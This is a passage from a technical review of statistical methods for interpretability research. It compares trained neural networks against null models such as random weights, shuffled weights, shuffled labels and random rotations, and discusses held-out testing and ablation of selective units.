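- a moment-matched model with all its weights replaced, including the embeddings;
- a moment-matched model that kept the trained embeddings;
- the model's actual weights at the start of training;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

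The control should have no interpretable features, because the model cannot match one occurrence of a word to another. Its scores are a baseline for what to expect when there are no such features to find.

Heap and colleagues automatically scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a feature and wrote a short explanation of what the feature responded to. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that had activated the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

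In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer in the smallest models. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to identify from an explanation.

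On most of the other standard measures, the randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the control. One of these measures, loss recovered, compares the language model's predictions before and after the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. It is meaningful only for the trained model, because the randomised models predict text badly with or without the replacement.

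The trained models differed less from the moment-matched models than from models in their true initial state, so the initial state is the weaker baseline for these measures. A researcher who used only the initial state would attribute some of the difference to learned features when it came from the scale of the weights.

A different measure did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most strongly and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

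$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

Here *q* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to the token "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later features were more abstract. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The randomised models' features were easy to explain because many responded to only one or a few tokens.

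A selectivity criterion could count a unit as selective for a concept when the unit responds to only one of the words that express it. Random weights can preserve the identity of a word well enough for units to pass in this way, so the baseline's pass rate will be high. It should be lower if the criterion requires responses to several words for the same concept.

Heap and colleagues also describe two experiments in which random networks did much worse. In one, the automatic scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer language models, which fits their own result that the gap is larger in small models. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be unusual because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, so the structure is already present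 in the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and isn't tied to any one move. If they are right, the strength of a random baseline depends on both the weights and how easily the concept can be read from the input.

These results don't show what proportion of units would pass. Heap and colleagues report aggregate scores rather than the share of features above a cut-off. Also, because an autoencoder is itself a trained network, it can find structure in random activations that no single unit displays.

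*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much this second reason matters. It evaluated more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. One measure used a simple classifier trained on the features whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. Every autoencoder's features did significantly better than the same number of channels taken directly from the language model. The channels' accuracy was 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Features match human concepts more closely than native channels do, and a baseline that is hard for features to beat may be easier for units to beat.

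The results of Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the choice of measure affects how clearly trained and random networks differ. They note that automatic explanation scores often fail to distinguish autoencoder designs. Measures that use labelled concepts were more sensitive to the language model itself. One design had a clear advantage at removing unwanted correlations in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M, a difference they attribute to the smaller model representing concepts such as spelling and professions less well. A random model has learned none of these concepts, so measures that use labels may distinguish it from a trained model better than explanation scores do, except for concepts that depend on single words.

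### A measure on which the two nulls agree

The nulls give different results only if the measure depends on both the values of the weights and their arrangement. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a complexity measure that does not depend on both. It studied grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early but starts getting new examples right only much later, and quite suddenly. The main network was a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96, wrapping round to 0 after 96.

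To measure the complexity of a layer's weights, Zhang and colleagues sorted them into four groups of equal size, from lowest to highest, and replaced each weight with its group number. They then divided the resulting grid into blocks of 4 by 4 and added up the complexity of the blocks:

$$K = \sum_b \left(\mathrm{CTM}(b) + \log_2 n_b\right)$$

CTM estimates how complex a block is from how often very simple computer programs produce it. The sum runs over the different blocks, and *n* is the number of times each one occurs. Repeating a block therefore adds much less to the total than a new block does.

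The complexity stayed high from step 100 to step 1,000, while the network was memorising its training examples. It fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalise, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then the grid had visible horizontal and vertical bands instead of looking like noise.

Shuffling the final weights must return the complexity to the level of a random network. Sorting divides each layer's weights into four groups of equal size, whatever their values. Shuffling the layer puts the group labels in random order, and so does drawing fresh weights and sorting those. Apart from ties between equal weights, the two procedures produce the same distribution of grids, so the choice between them cannot affect the result. The fall in complexity during training therefore reflects the arrangement of the weights and not their size.

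A unit's response depends on how large each weight is, as well as on the rank order of the weights. To find out why a weight-shuffled null and a moment-matched null give different pass rates, a researcher could replace the weights in the shuffled network with Gaussian values in the same rank order, keeping the layer's mean and variance, and count the selective units again. If the pass rate moves to that of the moment-matched null, the difference came from the shape of the weight distribution.

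### Reporting the comparison

Suppose a researcher has the trained network's pass rate, *r*, and the pass rates of *N* null networks, with an average of *r*₀. The simplest summaries are the difference and the ratio:

$$D = r - r_0, \qquad R = \frac{r}{r_0}$$

Both the difference between the trained and untrained rates and their ratio are worth reporting, because either can mislead on its own. Prince and colleagues found rates of 35.7% for trained networks and 14.6% for untrained ones, a difference of 21.1 percentage points and a ratio of 2.4. Rates of 0.5% and 0.1% have a ratio of 5 but differ by only 0.4 points, or four units in a layer of 1,000.

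Ratios are also unstable when the null's pass rate is close to zero. At a cut-off of 1.5 in the worked example, a layer of 1,000 Gaussian units would have 0.8 selective units on average. If the units were independent, about 45% of the null networks would have none, and their ratios would be infinite. It is therefore better to divide by the average pass rate over all the null networks than to average the separate ratios.

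The spread of pass rates across the null networks shows how unusual the trained network is. Baek and colleagues found an average of 250 face units per null network, with a standard deviation of 63. A hypothetical trained network with 400 face units would be 2.4 standard deviations above that average, which is fairly unusual but not extraordinary.

The trained network's lead should be divided by the standard deviation, 63 units, which measures how much individual networks vary. The standard error, 6.3 units with 100 networks, measures how precisely the researcher knows their average. Dividing by the standard error would make almost any difference look significant.

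A p-value can come directly from the ranking of the networks, with no need to assume a bell curve:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks with a pass rate of at least } r}{N + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network. If the trained network were no different from the null networks, it would be equally likely to have any of the *N* + 1 ranks, ignoring ties. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(*N* + 1), however much the trained network differs from the null networks. Ten null networks can't give a p-value below 0.09, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05, 99 to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001.

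Testing several layers or concepts requires more null networks. With a Bonferroni correction, a study of five layers needs a p-value of 0.01 or lower in each, and therefore at least 99 null networks. A study of ten concepts in each of five layers needs at least 999. Null networks need no training, so the researcher only has to pass the test images through each one.

Additional null networks cannot make up for having only one trained network, because another training run might give a different result. With several trained networks, the researcher can subtract the average pass rate of each network's shuffles from that network's own pass rate and treat each difference as one observation. If positive and negative differences are equally likely under the null, the probability that all five differences from five networks are positive is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

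The same approach can show whether the two nulls differ. Suppose each has a standard deviation equal to a quarter of its average, as for the face units. With ten networks of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 11%, so it would have to exceed about 22% to be distinguishable from chance variation. With 100 of each, about 7% would be enough.

The order of the nulls can reverse as the cut-off changes, so a plot of pass rate against cut-off for the trained network and both nulls is more informative than the pass rate at a single cut-off. A researcher who searches many cut-offs for the largest gap has to repeat that search for every null network. Otherwise the p-value will be too small, because any network would probably show a sizeable gap at some cut-off.

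The choice of denominator can also reverse the result. Suppose 6% of units pass in a trained network where every unit responds to some image, and 4% pass in its shuffled version, where half the units are silent. If only the units that respond are counted, the shuffled network's pass rate is 8%, which is higher than the trained network's 6%.

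## Which claim each null model can test

A trained network can show more selectivity than one null model but not another. These results conflict only if both null models test the same claim, which they usually don't.

### The logic of the comparison

An argument from a null model to a claim has three premises:

1. The null network lacks the property that the claim asserts.
2. The null network keeps everything else that could have produced the observed pass rate.
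3. The trained network's pass rate exceeds the null's by more than chance would explain.

If all three premises are true, the rival explanations can't explain why the trained network scores higher than the null, because they apply equally to both. Only the third premise is statistical, so adding more null networks can't fix a problem with the other two.

If a null model lacks both the claimed property and the feature behind a rival explanation, either could account for the trained network beating it, so the result is weak evidence for the claim. A null model that keeps part of the claimed property can make a real effect look small or absent, so failing to beat it does little to show that the claim is false.

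*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard analyses found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It lists several null models for neural networks, including random weights, re-initialised blocks, random rotations, partly trained networks and shuffled labels. Each tests a different claim, so the paper recommends that researchers report which they chose. The table lists suitable null models for four common claims.

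| Claim | Null model | What the null removes | What beating it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses depend on the concept | Label-shuffled | The link between labels and responses | The units may respond to a simpler feature that goes with the concept |
| Training produced the selectivity | Random-initialisation | Everything that training changed | Any general effect of training, such as sparsity, may be the cause |
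| The learned arrangement of weights produced it | Weight-shuffled | The positions of the weights | The starting weights may have been lucky, or the shuffle may have silenced units |
| Single units carry the concept | Random rotation | The match between concepts and units | The architecture may produce the match without training |

### Shuffling labels

To test a whole layer, a researcher shuffles the labels once, rescores every unit with the shuffled labels and counts how many pass. Repeating this gives a distribution of pass rates. Because all units share each shuffle, units with the same filter stay correlated, as they are in the real test. If the images come in groups, such as several photographs of one person, each group's labels have to move together.

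An ordinary label shuffle also breaks any link between the concept and simpler features, so it is a weak baseline for the claim that units respond to faces rather than, say, brightness. Researchers can fix this by swapping labels only between images of similar brightness. Brightness then predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones, so units that respond only to brightness will also pass the selectivity test under the shuffled labels.

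As with the simulated brain cells, passing a label shuffle does not show whether training produced the result. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews to some extent from the activations of a language model with random weights. The activations carried information about sentiment, but the model had not learned it.

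Other papers also match the null to the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on how language models explain their own answers, compares a learned direction in the model's activations with two nulls. Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect, and a random direction with the same covariance tests whether any typical direction could. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles labels to test whether a classifier can separate two sets of conditions. To test whether different conditions share a geometry, it permutes the units separately in each condition, which keeps each condition's activations but breaks the correspondence between conditions.

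### Rotating the axes

A layer with 256 channels describes each position in an image with 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. A concept may line up with one of these axes or with a direction that mixes many of them. To test which, researchers apply a random rotation. This replaces every channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels while preserving the distances between points.

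Take two units with independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. Faces raise the first unit's response by 2 and don't affect the second, so their d-primes are 2 and 0. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new d-primes are 1.41 and −1.41. With a cut-off of 1.5, one unit passes before the rotation and none pass after it. The rotation preserves the information about faces, because (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/√2 gives back the first unit exactly.

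The same is true of any number of units. If *Q* is the rotation, a classifier with weights *w* on the original activations has an exact counterpart with weights *Qw* on the rotated ones:

$$w \cdot a = (Qw) \cdot (Qa)$$

A linear classifier can read the same information from the activations after the rotation as before it. The next layer can also undo the rotation, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out, so the network could compute the same output from the rotated activations.

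Rotation can raise the pass rate as well as lower it. If the noise is independent and equal across units, rotation spreads selectivity across them without changing the sum of the squared d-primes. Suppose ten of 256 channels have a d-prime of 2 and the rest have a d-prime of zero. After a random rotation, a typical d-prime is about 0.4. With a cut-off of 1, the number of face-selective channels falls from ten to between one and two, but with a cut-off of 0.3 it rises to about 57. This is another reason to report pass rates over a range of cut-offs.

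Rotation also limits the choice of measure, because rotated responses can be negative even if the originals could not. Indices that divide one average response by another then stop making sense, but d-prime and average precision still work.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues ran the best-known rotation test in 2017. The default view at the time was that a single unit was no more interpretable than a random mixture of units. If that were true, rotating a layer should change which concepts its channels matched, but not how many.

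They tested this on the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, counting how many different concepts its channels detected at their overlap cut-off of 0.04. A random rotation reduced this number by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in both. To check that the rotated layer was still useful, they retrained the layers above it from scratch, and accuracy reached 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without.

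Freiesleben (2023) objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the cut-off of 0.04 is very low and that even the best examples overlap by only about 30%. He adds that as many as 37 units in one network matched "airplane", so concepts and units don't correspond one to one.

The scoring method partly explains the low overlaps. It keeps only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, so for a concept that covers 5% of the image area, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.1. A channel that responded at random would score about 0.005, so a score of 0.04 is well above chance, though far from a close match. A lenient cut-off can't by itself explain the 80% fall, because the same cut-off applied before and after the rotation.

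The rotation result doesn't show that training aligned the concepts with the channels. Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet among their networks, but they got more direct evidence about training by following one network as it learned. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each.

Some alignment could exist without training. A ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, so the points cluster along the original axes, and rotation disturbs this pattern. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found that activation functions themselves create preferred axes, which activations tend to follow. A researcher has to run the rotation test on an untrained network as well before crediting training with the alignment.

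### Combining rotation with random initialisation

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, combined the two nulls. They studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model adds to. For every unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences.

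Across 12 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation of one model, and it was higher with the original units in every pair. The original units also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, better than randomly rotated ones did. However, a rotation chosen to give the best match did far better than the original units in all 12 models. The original units are therefore better than random directions, but most of the information about these features lies in other directions.

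To find out when this advantage arose, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random starting point. Before training, the original units beat rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training the advantage had grown to 0.014, so most of it was learned.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) had found a similar advantage in image classifiers. Networks trained from different random starts matched each other better in their own units than in rotated axes.

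A unit can pass either comparison without representing only one concept. As de Varda and colleagues note, it can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to many other things.

### Two studies with several nulls

Two studies from 2026 applied several nulls to the same models. Both examined a model's activations as a whole rather than the selectivity of single units, but the same logic applies to selectivity.

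*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how the models arrange genes in their activation space. About 27 gave positive results against their main null, but fewer than 15 remained positive against the strictest null.

One hypothesis was that genes whose activations lie close together tend to regulate each other. Using diffusion distance, a measure of closeness, to identify regulatory pairs raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.017. But genes that are active in the same cells also lie close together, whether or not one regulates the other. When Kendiukhov shuffled the labels only among pairs with similar joint activity, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets.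 The stricter null was the right one because it preserved the effect of joint activity, which the weaker null had removed.

Another result is harder to interpret. In every dataset, the arrangement of genes contained more loops than a version with shuffled features in at least 11 of the model's 12 layers. Kendiukhov then linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and randomly rewired the links, keeping the number of links per gene. But none of the 24 tests against this null was significant.

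Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours. If that were the whole explanation, the rewired version should have had fewer loops than the original, because rewiring changes the neighbours. Random rewiring may have created loops of its own, since it tends to replace tight clusters with long-range links. In that case the null also had the claimed property, and we learn little from the original's failure to beat it.

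Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested pretrained models of brain-wave recordings. A simple classifier used each model's activations to make a diagnosis or detect a seizure. The table compares two of the models, REVE and BIOT, with copies that had random weights. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, and the last column gives the p-value against shuffled labels.

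| Model and task | Pretrained | Random weights | Gain (points) | Label shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.767 | 0.574 | +19.3 | 0.099 |
| REVE, seizure or no seizure | 0.793 | 0.691 | +10.2 | 0.0099 |
| BIOT, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.633 | +5.4 | 0.0198 |
| BIOT, Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.836 | 0.835 | +0.1 | 0.0099 |
| REVE, normal, mild impairment or dementia | 0.570 | 0.667 | −9.7 | Not tested |

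The gain from pretraining ranged from −9.7 to +19.3 percentage points, so in one task the random network did better. BIOT's activations carried information about the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, scoring 0.836 compared with an average of 0.503 for shuffled labels. But one copy with random weights did almost exactly as well, so there is no sign that pretraining supplied the information.

The first row looks like the reverse case, with a large gain over random weights but no significant result against shuffled labels. Training can't have produced information that isn't there, so the mismatch probably arises because the two tests used different data. The comparison with random weights scored short segments of each recording, while the label shuffle used one average per participant. With only 59 participants, the scores for shuffled labels varied widely, so the label shuffle could easily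 have missed a real effect.

Zare also compared the models with conventional classifiers, since showing that a model is better in practice requires a different baseline. REVE detected seizures better than both the random-weight and shuffled-label baselines. It led the strongest conventional classifier by 5.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 11.2.

### When random weights and shuffled weights disagree

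A unit can pass a selectivity test against random initialisation but fail it against a weight shuffle. In the earlier worked example, 0.08% of units with Gaussian weights had an absolute d-prime above 1.5, compared with 5% of units that kept one dominant weight after shuffling. A trained unit with a d-prime of 1.6 would therefore be exceptional compared with the Gaussian units but only uncommon compared with the shuffled ones.

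This result is compatible with the claim that training made the unit selective, since training produced the dominant weight. It doesn't support the claim that training put that weight in the right place, because one shuffled unit in 20 has a d-prime at least as high by chance. The whole layer gives better evidence. If 30% of its units had d-primes this high, chance would be a poor explanation.

If shuffling the weights leaves most units in a layer inactive, few shuffled units will reach even a modest selectivity score. An ordinary trained unit can then look exceptional compared with the shuffled units but not with randomly initialised ones.

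For a whole layer, a researcher can separate the possible causes by also shuffling the network's starting weights. Let *r* be a pass rate, with T for the trained network, 0 for the same network before training, and S for the average over shuffles:

$$r_T - r_0 = (r_T - r_{TS}) + (r_{TS} - r_{0S}) + (r_{0S} - r_0)$$

The first bracket is the effect of how the trained weight values are arranged. The second is the effect of the change in those values during training, and the third corrects for chance variation in the starting weights. The table applies this breakdown to three invented networks, each with a pass rate of 10% after training.

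| | Start | Start, shuffled | Trained, shuffled | Arrangement | Values | Start correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Network B | 10% | 10% | 3% | +7 | −7 | 0 |
| Network C | 10% | 2% | 2% | +8 | 0 | −8 |

Network A has a higher pass rate than the random-initialisation baseline but not the shuffled one, so training raised its pass rate only by changing the values of the weights. Network B has a higher pass rate than the shuffled baseline but not the random-initialisation one. Without the learned arrangement, its new weight values would have made most units unselective.

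Network C has a higher pass rate than its own shuffles and would also have a higher one than most freshly initialised networks. Yet training did not change its pass rate, which was unusually high from the start because of its initial weights. The case is extreme, but the number of face units varied widely between random AlexNets, so some chance variation of this kind is normal. To attribute an arrangement of weights to learning, a researcher needs to test the network's initial weights as well as its shuffles.

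### Should a result have to beat the strictest null?

In one test, Kendiukhov took the 95th percentile of the results under each null and required the real result to exceed the highest of these. The real result fell short by 0.005 on average. It passed by 0.012 in immune tissue and failed in both lung datasets.

This rule makes it harder to pick a convenient null. Kendiukhov found at least 15 hypotheses with large raw effects that disappeared under strict controls, and a paper that reported only a weak null could have presented any of them as a discovery. The rule also suits claims where several nulls all lack the claimed property and each leaves a different rival explanation possible, because the result must then beat them all.

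Requiring an effect to beat every null reduces statistical power, even when every null is suitable. If a real effect has an 80% chance of beating each of four nulls, and these chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of beating all four.

A more serious objection is that a null may be strict because it keeps part of the effect being tested. In the extreme case, the null is an exact copy of the trained network, so the trained network can't have a higher pass rate. Suppose 2% of units pass without any learned structure, and learned structure adds 8 percentage points, so 10% pass in the trained network. A null that keeps three-quarters of this structure might have a pass rate of 8%, only 2 points lower. If the null's pass rate varies by 1.5 points between shuffles, that difference isn't significant, even though learning accounts for most of the selective units.

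A result from Kendiukhov shows how hard it can be to tell a fair null from one that hides an effect. The strongest finding concerned genes that a regulator switches on or off, and it passed the strict controls in every group of tests. Adding information from biological databases raised the effect from 0.094 to 0.134, but the larger effect didn't pass in any group. Kendiukhov explains that the added information overlapped with structure that the nulls preserved. The nulls may have correctly shown that the extra gain came from the databases and not from the model, or they may have absorbed part of a real effect. The pass rates alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

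Strictness is therefore a good criterion only among nulls that lack the claimed property. Suppose the claim is that the learned arrangement of weights makes a layer's units face-selective. Shuffling weights across the layer and shuffling them within each unit's incoming weights both remove that arrangement, so the trained network should beat the stricter of the two. A sign-preserving shuffle doesn't qualify, because it leaves much of the arrangement in place. Beating it is strong evidence for the claim, but the claim may still be true if the trained network doesn't.

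## Testing selective units on new stimuli and by ablation

Even if a pass rate is far above the rate in every null model, the units that passed may lose their preference on other stimuli, be tuned differently than claimed, or make no difference to what the network does.

### Why the best units score too high

A unit's measured selectivity score combines its real selectivity with an error that depends on which stimuli the researcher happened to use. The highest-scoring units usually rank so high partly because this error raised their scores. The same errors don't recur with new stimuli, so these units' average score falls.

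With few stimuli, the errors can be very large. The table shows the d-prime that the best of 100,000 units would typically reach if none had a real preference, assuming independent units and normally distributed responses. On new stimuli, the same units would have an average d-prime of zero.

| Stimuli per class | Typical d-prime of the best unit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.4 |

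Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In one of their examples, a treatment doesn't change the average firing rate of a group of neurons. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the groups changed differently. But neurons with unusually low readings before the treatment would tend to have higher readings afterwards even if the treatment did nothing. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about double dipping back to the 1940s and notes that it is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

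Comparing pass rates with a null model doesn't correct the scores of the units that passed. The usual remedy is to choose units with one part of the data and score them on the rest. *Truth Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons linked to truthful answers in language models, does this with two halves of its dataset.

Splitting the data at random removes the favourable errors, but both halves still share any peculiarities of the stimulus set. The untrained units that Prince and colleagues studied lost their preferences on more varied images, but would probably have kept them on a random half of the original ones. To support a claim about faces in general, the second stimulus set should therefore differ from the first in its kinds of faces and other objects.

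Selection also biases the comparison with a null model in favour of the trained network if a researcher compares its best unit with an average unit in a random network. As with a search over cut-offs, the researcher has to repeat the search in every null network, using the same stimuli and the same number of candidates.

Wu and colleagues checked several claims about selectivity in 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one representative model, the d-prime of the best concept neurons fell from about 6 to about 2 on new stimuli. The size of this drop in the other 16 models is unknown.

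Wu and colleagues used only about three to eight sentences per concept to build directions for steering the models. If they scored single neurons on sets of similar size, chance alone could produce a best score near 6. The held-out score of 2 is still substantial. If responses are normally distributed, a sentence about the concept would activate the neuron more strongly than a sentence not about it around 92% of the time. But there is little reason to think that concepts scoring below the pseudo-concept null had a dedicated neuron.

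### How the selection rule can determine the tuning

Number neurons in animals have bell-shaped tuning curves that peak at a preferred number, but a neuron whose response only rises or only falls as number increases also carries information about number. Wu and colleagues found that the type of tuning they observed depended on how they selected the neurons.

They gave each model the prompt "The number is *n*" for every number from 1 to 40. In all 17 models, the best neuron's response correlated strongly with number on held-out data (0.68 to 0.98). None of the neurons ranked highest by this correlation had a bell-shaped response curve. Linear correlation misses such neurons, because a response that peaks halfway through the range and falls equally on both sides has zero correlation with number.

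Wu and colleagues then selected the 30 neurons in each model whose responses best fitted a quadratic curve on held-out numbers. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if the curve peaked between 5 and 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line did. Between 0% and 43% of the 30 were bell-shaped, depending on the model. Such neurons were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent in the Qwen models.

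The second rule is fairer but still favours some response shapes. A quadratic curve is broad, so it fits a narrow peak badly. If a noiseless neuron's response follows a bell curve centred between 20 and 21, with a standard deviation of 2, a quadratic explains only about 25% of the variance. A straight line explains all the variance of a neuron whose response rises steadily. The sharply tuned neuron would therefore rank far lower, despite being the better number detector. The share of neurons with bell-shaped responses could be higher under a rule that fitted peaks of different widths.

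A neuron that prefers 17 may be responding to the digits rather than the quantity. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's responses to numerals with its responses to number words such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the numeral and number-word tuning curves was 0.59 to 0.70 for neurons with bell-shaped tuning.

Randomly chosen neurons from the same models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if the baseline were zero. A trained model may represent "17" and "seventeen" similarly before either reaches the neuron, which would make many neurons respond alike to both. The bell-shaped neurons had higher correlations than the random ones, by a large margin in Phi but only a modest one in Ministral, so their tuning seems to go somewhat beyond what neurons in these models generally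 share.

The study's nulls were shuffled labels, pseudo-concepts, random directions and the ablation of random neurons. It did not include a network with random or shuffled weights, so the results provide a good deal of evidence about whether selectivity is reliable, but not about whether training produced it.

For the test across number formats, a fully randomised network might be a weak baseline. If its embeddings were also random, "17" and "seventeen" would start with unrelated representations, and the correlation would probably be close to zero. Comparison with the random neurons from the trained model is a harder test, although it addresses a different question.

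In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder compared tuning before and after training. The untrained units' preferred numbers clustered at the ends of the range from zero to four. About 33% of these units preferred zero, compared with 20% of the units that passed the selectivity test after training.

If the untrained preferences were only noise, each of the five numbers should be preferred by about 20% of the units. The clustering suggests that the units responded to something that changed with number. But a unit whose response only falls as dots appear counts as preferring zero, even if it has no other tuning. The pass rate counts this unit the same as one that peaks at two and responds less to one and three.

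The untrained units' responses were also less consistent. On tuning curves scaled from 0 to 1, the average standard error was 0.35 before training and 0.043 after. A typical curve was therefore about three standard errors high before training and about 23 after. With that much error, an untrained unit's peak could easily move to a different number on a new set of images, so testing the preferred number on held-out images matters most in the untrained network.

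### Removing language units

Even if a unit's tuning is reliable, the network may not depend on it. Researchers test this by ablation, setting chosen units to zero or another constant and measuring what the network can no longer do. The usual control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen units.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used this approach after finding language-selective units in 18 language models. They borrowed their selection method from brain imaging. Each model read 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, all 12 words long, and they used a t-test to compare each unit's responses to the two. The units were the outputs of the model's layers, so a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units had 131,072 candidates. They chose the units with the highest t values.

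AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the selected units in 10 of the 18 models and tested the models on three separate collections of language tasks. This avoids double dipping, because the sentences used to choose the units were not also used to measure the damage. For the control, they drew random units from the rest of each model and repeated the draw three times.

Removing the top 1% of language units lowered the average score across the ten models from 73.3 to 44.8, while removing random units lowered it only to 70.9. In BLiMP, one of the collections, models must prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing gives 50%. Without their language units, half the models scored below 56%, compared with at least 80% when intact. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing random units, but repeated "fool" after losing its language units.

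Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, dispute that this identifies a language network. Setting a unit to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training, so performance may fall even if the unit's information was unimportant. They also note that some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Storing these activations at lower precision can ruin a model's performance. If the selection method tends to choose such outliers, ablating ordinary random units is too weak a control.

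The t statistic partly answers this objection. Multiplying all of a unit's responses by 20 leaves its t value unchanged, so large responses alone can't put a unit in the top 1%. But outliers could still be among the chosen units for other reasons, and removing a few of them might cause much of the damage.

In Gemma-2B, removing the top 0.125% of language units, fewer than 50, lowered the average score from 69.7 to 45.4. Removing a random 0.5% of units had almost no effect, but removing a random 1% lowered the score to 60.3. One explanation is that a random draw occasionally included a few critical units.

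The language units were also concentrated in certain layers, whereas the random units were spread over the whole model. A better control would use random units from the same layers, with typical activation sizes matched to those of the language units. If ablating the language units still did much more damage, neither activation size nor location could explain the difference.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they chose the top 1% of units using 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured the effect of ablating them on another 500 pairs. The selection was reliable, as the units chosen from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. With randomly assigned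 labels, the overlap was about 1%, as expected for two random sets.

The damage was smaller than in the earlier experiment and depended heavily on the amount removed.

| Units removed | Drop with selected units (points) | Drop with random units (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing a random 5% of units did almost as much harm as removing the selected 5%. General damage to the model may have hidden most of the difference, so testing several ablation sizes is more informative than testing one. The effect also varied widely across the seven models. With 1% of units removed, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Gemma and Mistral together account for more than 60% of the total drop.

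Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced the selected units' activations with an average instead of zero. Accuracy then fell by 7.88 points, compared with 5.82 for random units. They used a single average over all units in the model rather than each unit's own average, and in most of the models it was close to zero. An outlier unit would therefore still receive a value that is unusual for it, so the result does not directly answer Hanna and colleagues.

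Ablation did not have significantly larger effects for the phenomena whose units were most consistent between halves of the data. Reliable selectivity and importance to the network are therefore separate findings, even when researchers measure both in the same units. Lado and Dobs found a similar mismatch in an image network, where channels' selectivity scores agreed only weakly with the damage from silencing them.

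How researchers rank units can also change an ablation's result. Wu and colleagues removed neurons selective for Chinese or English. When they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five.

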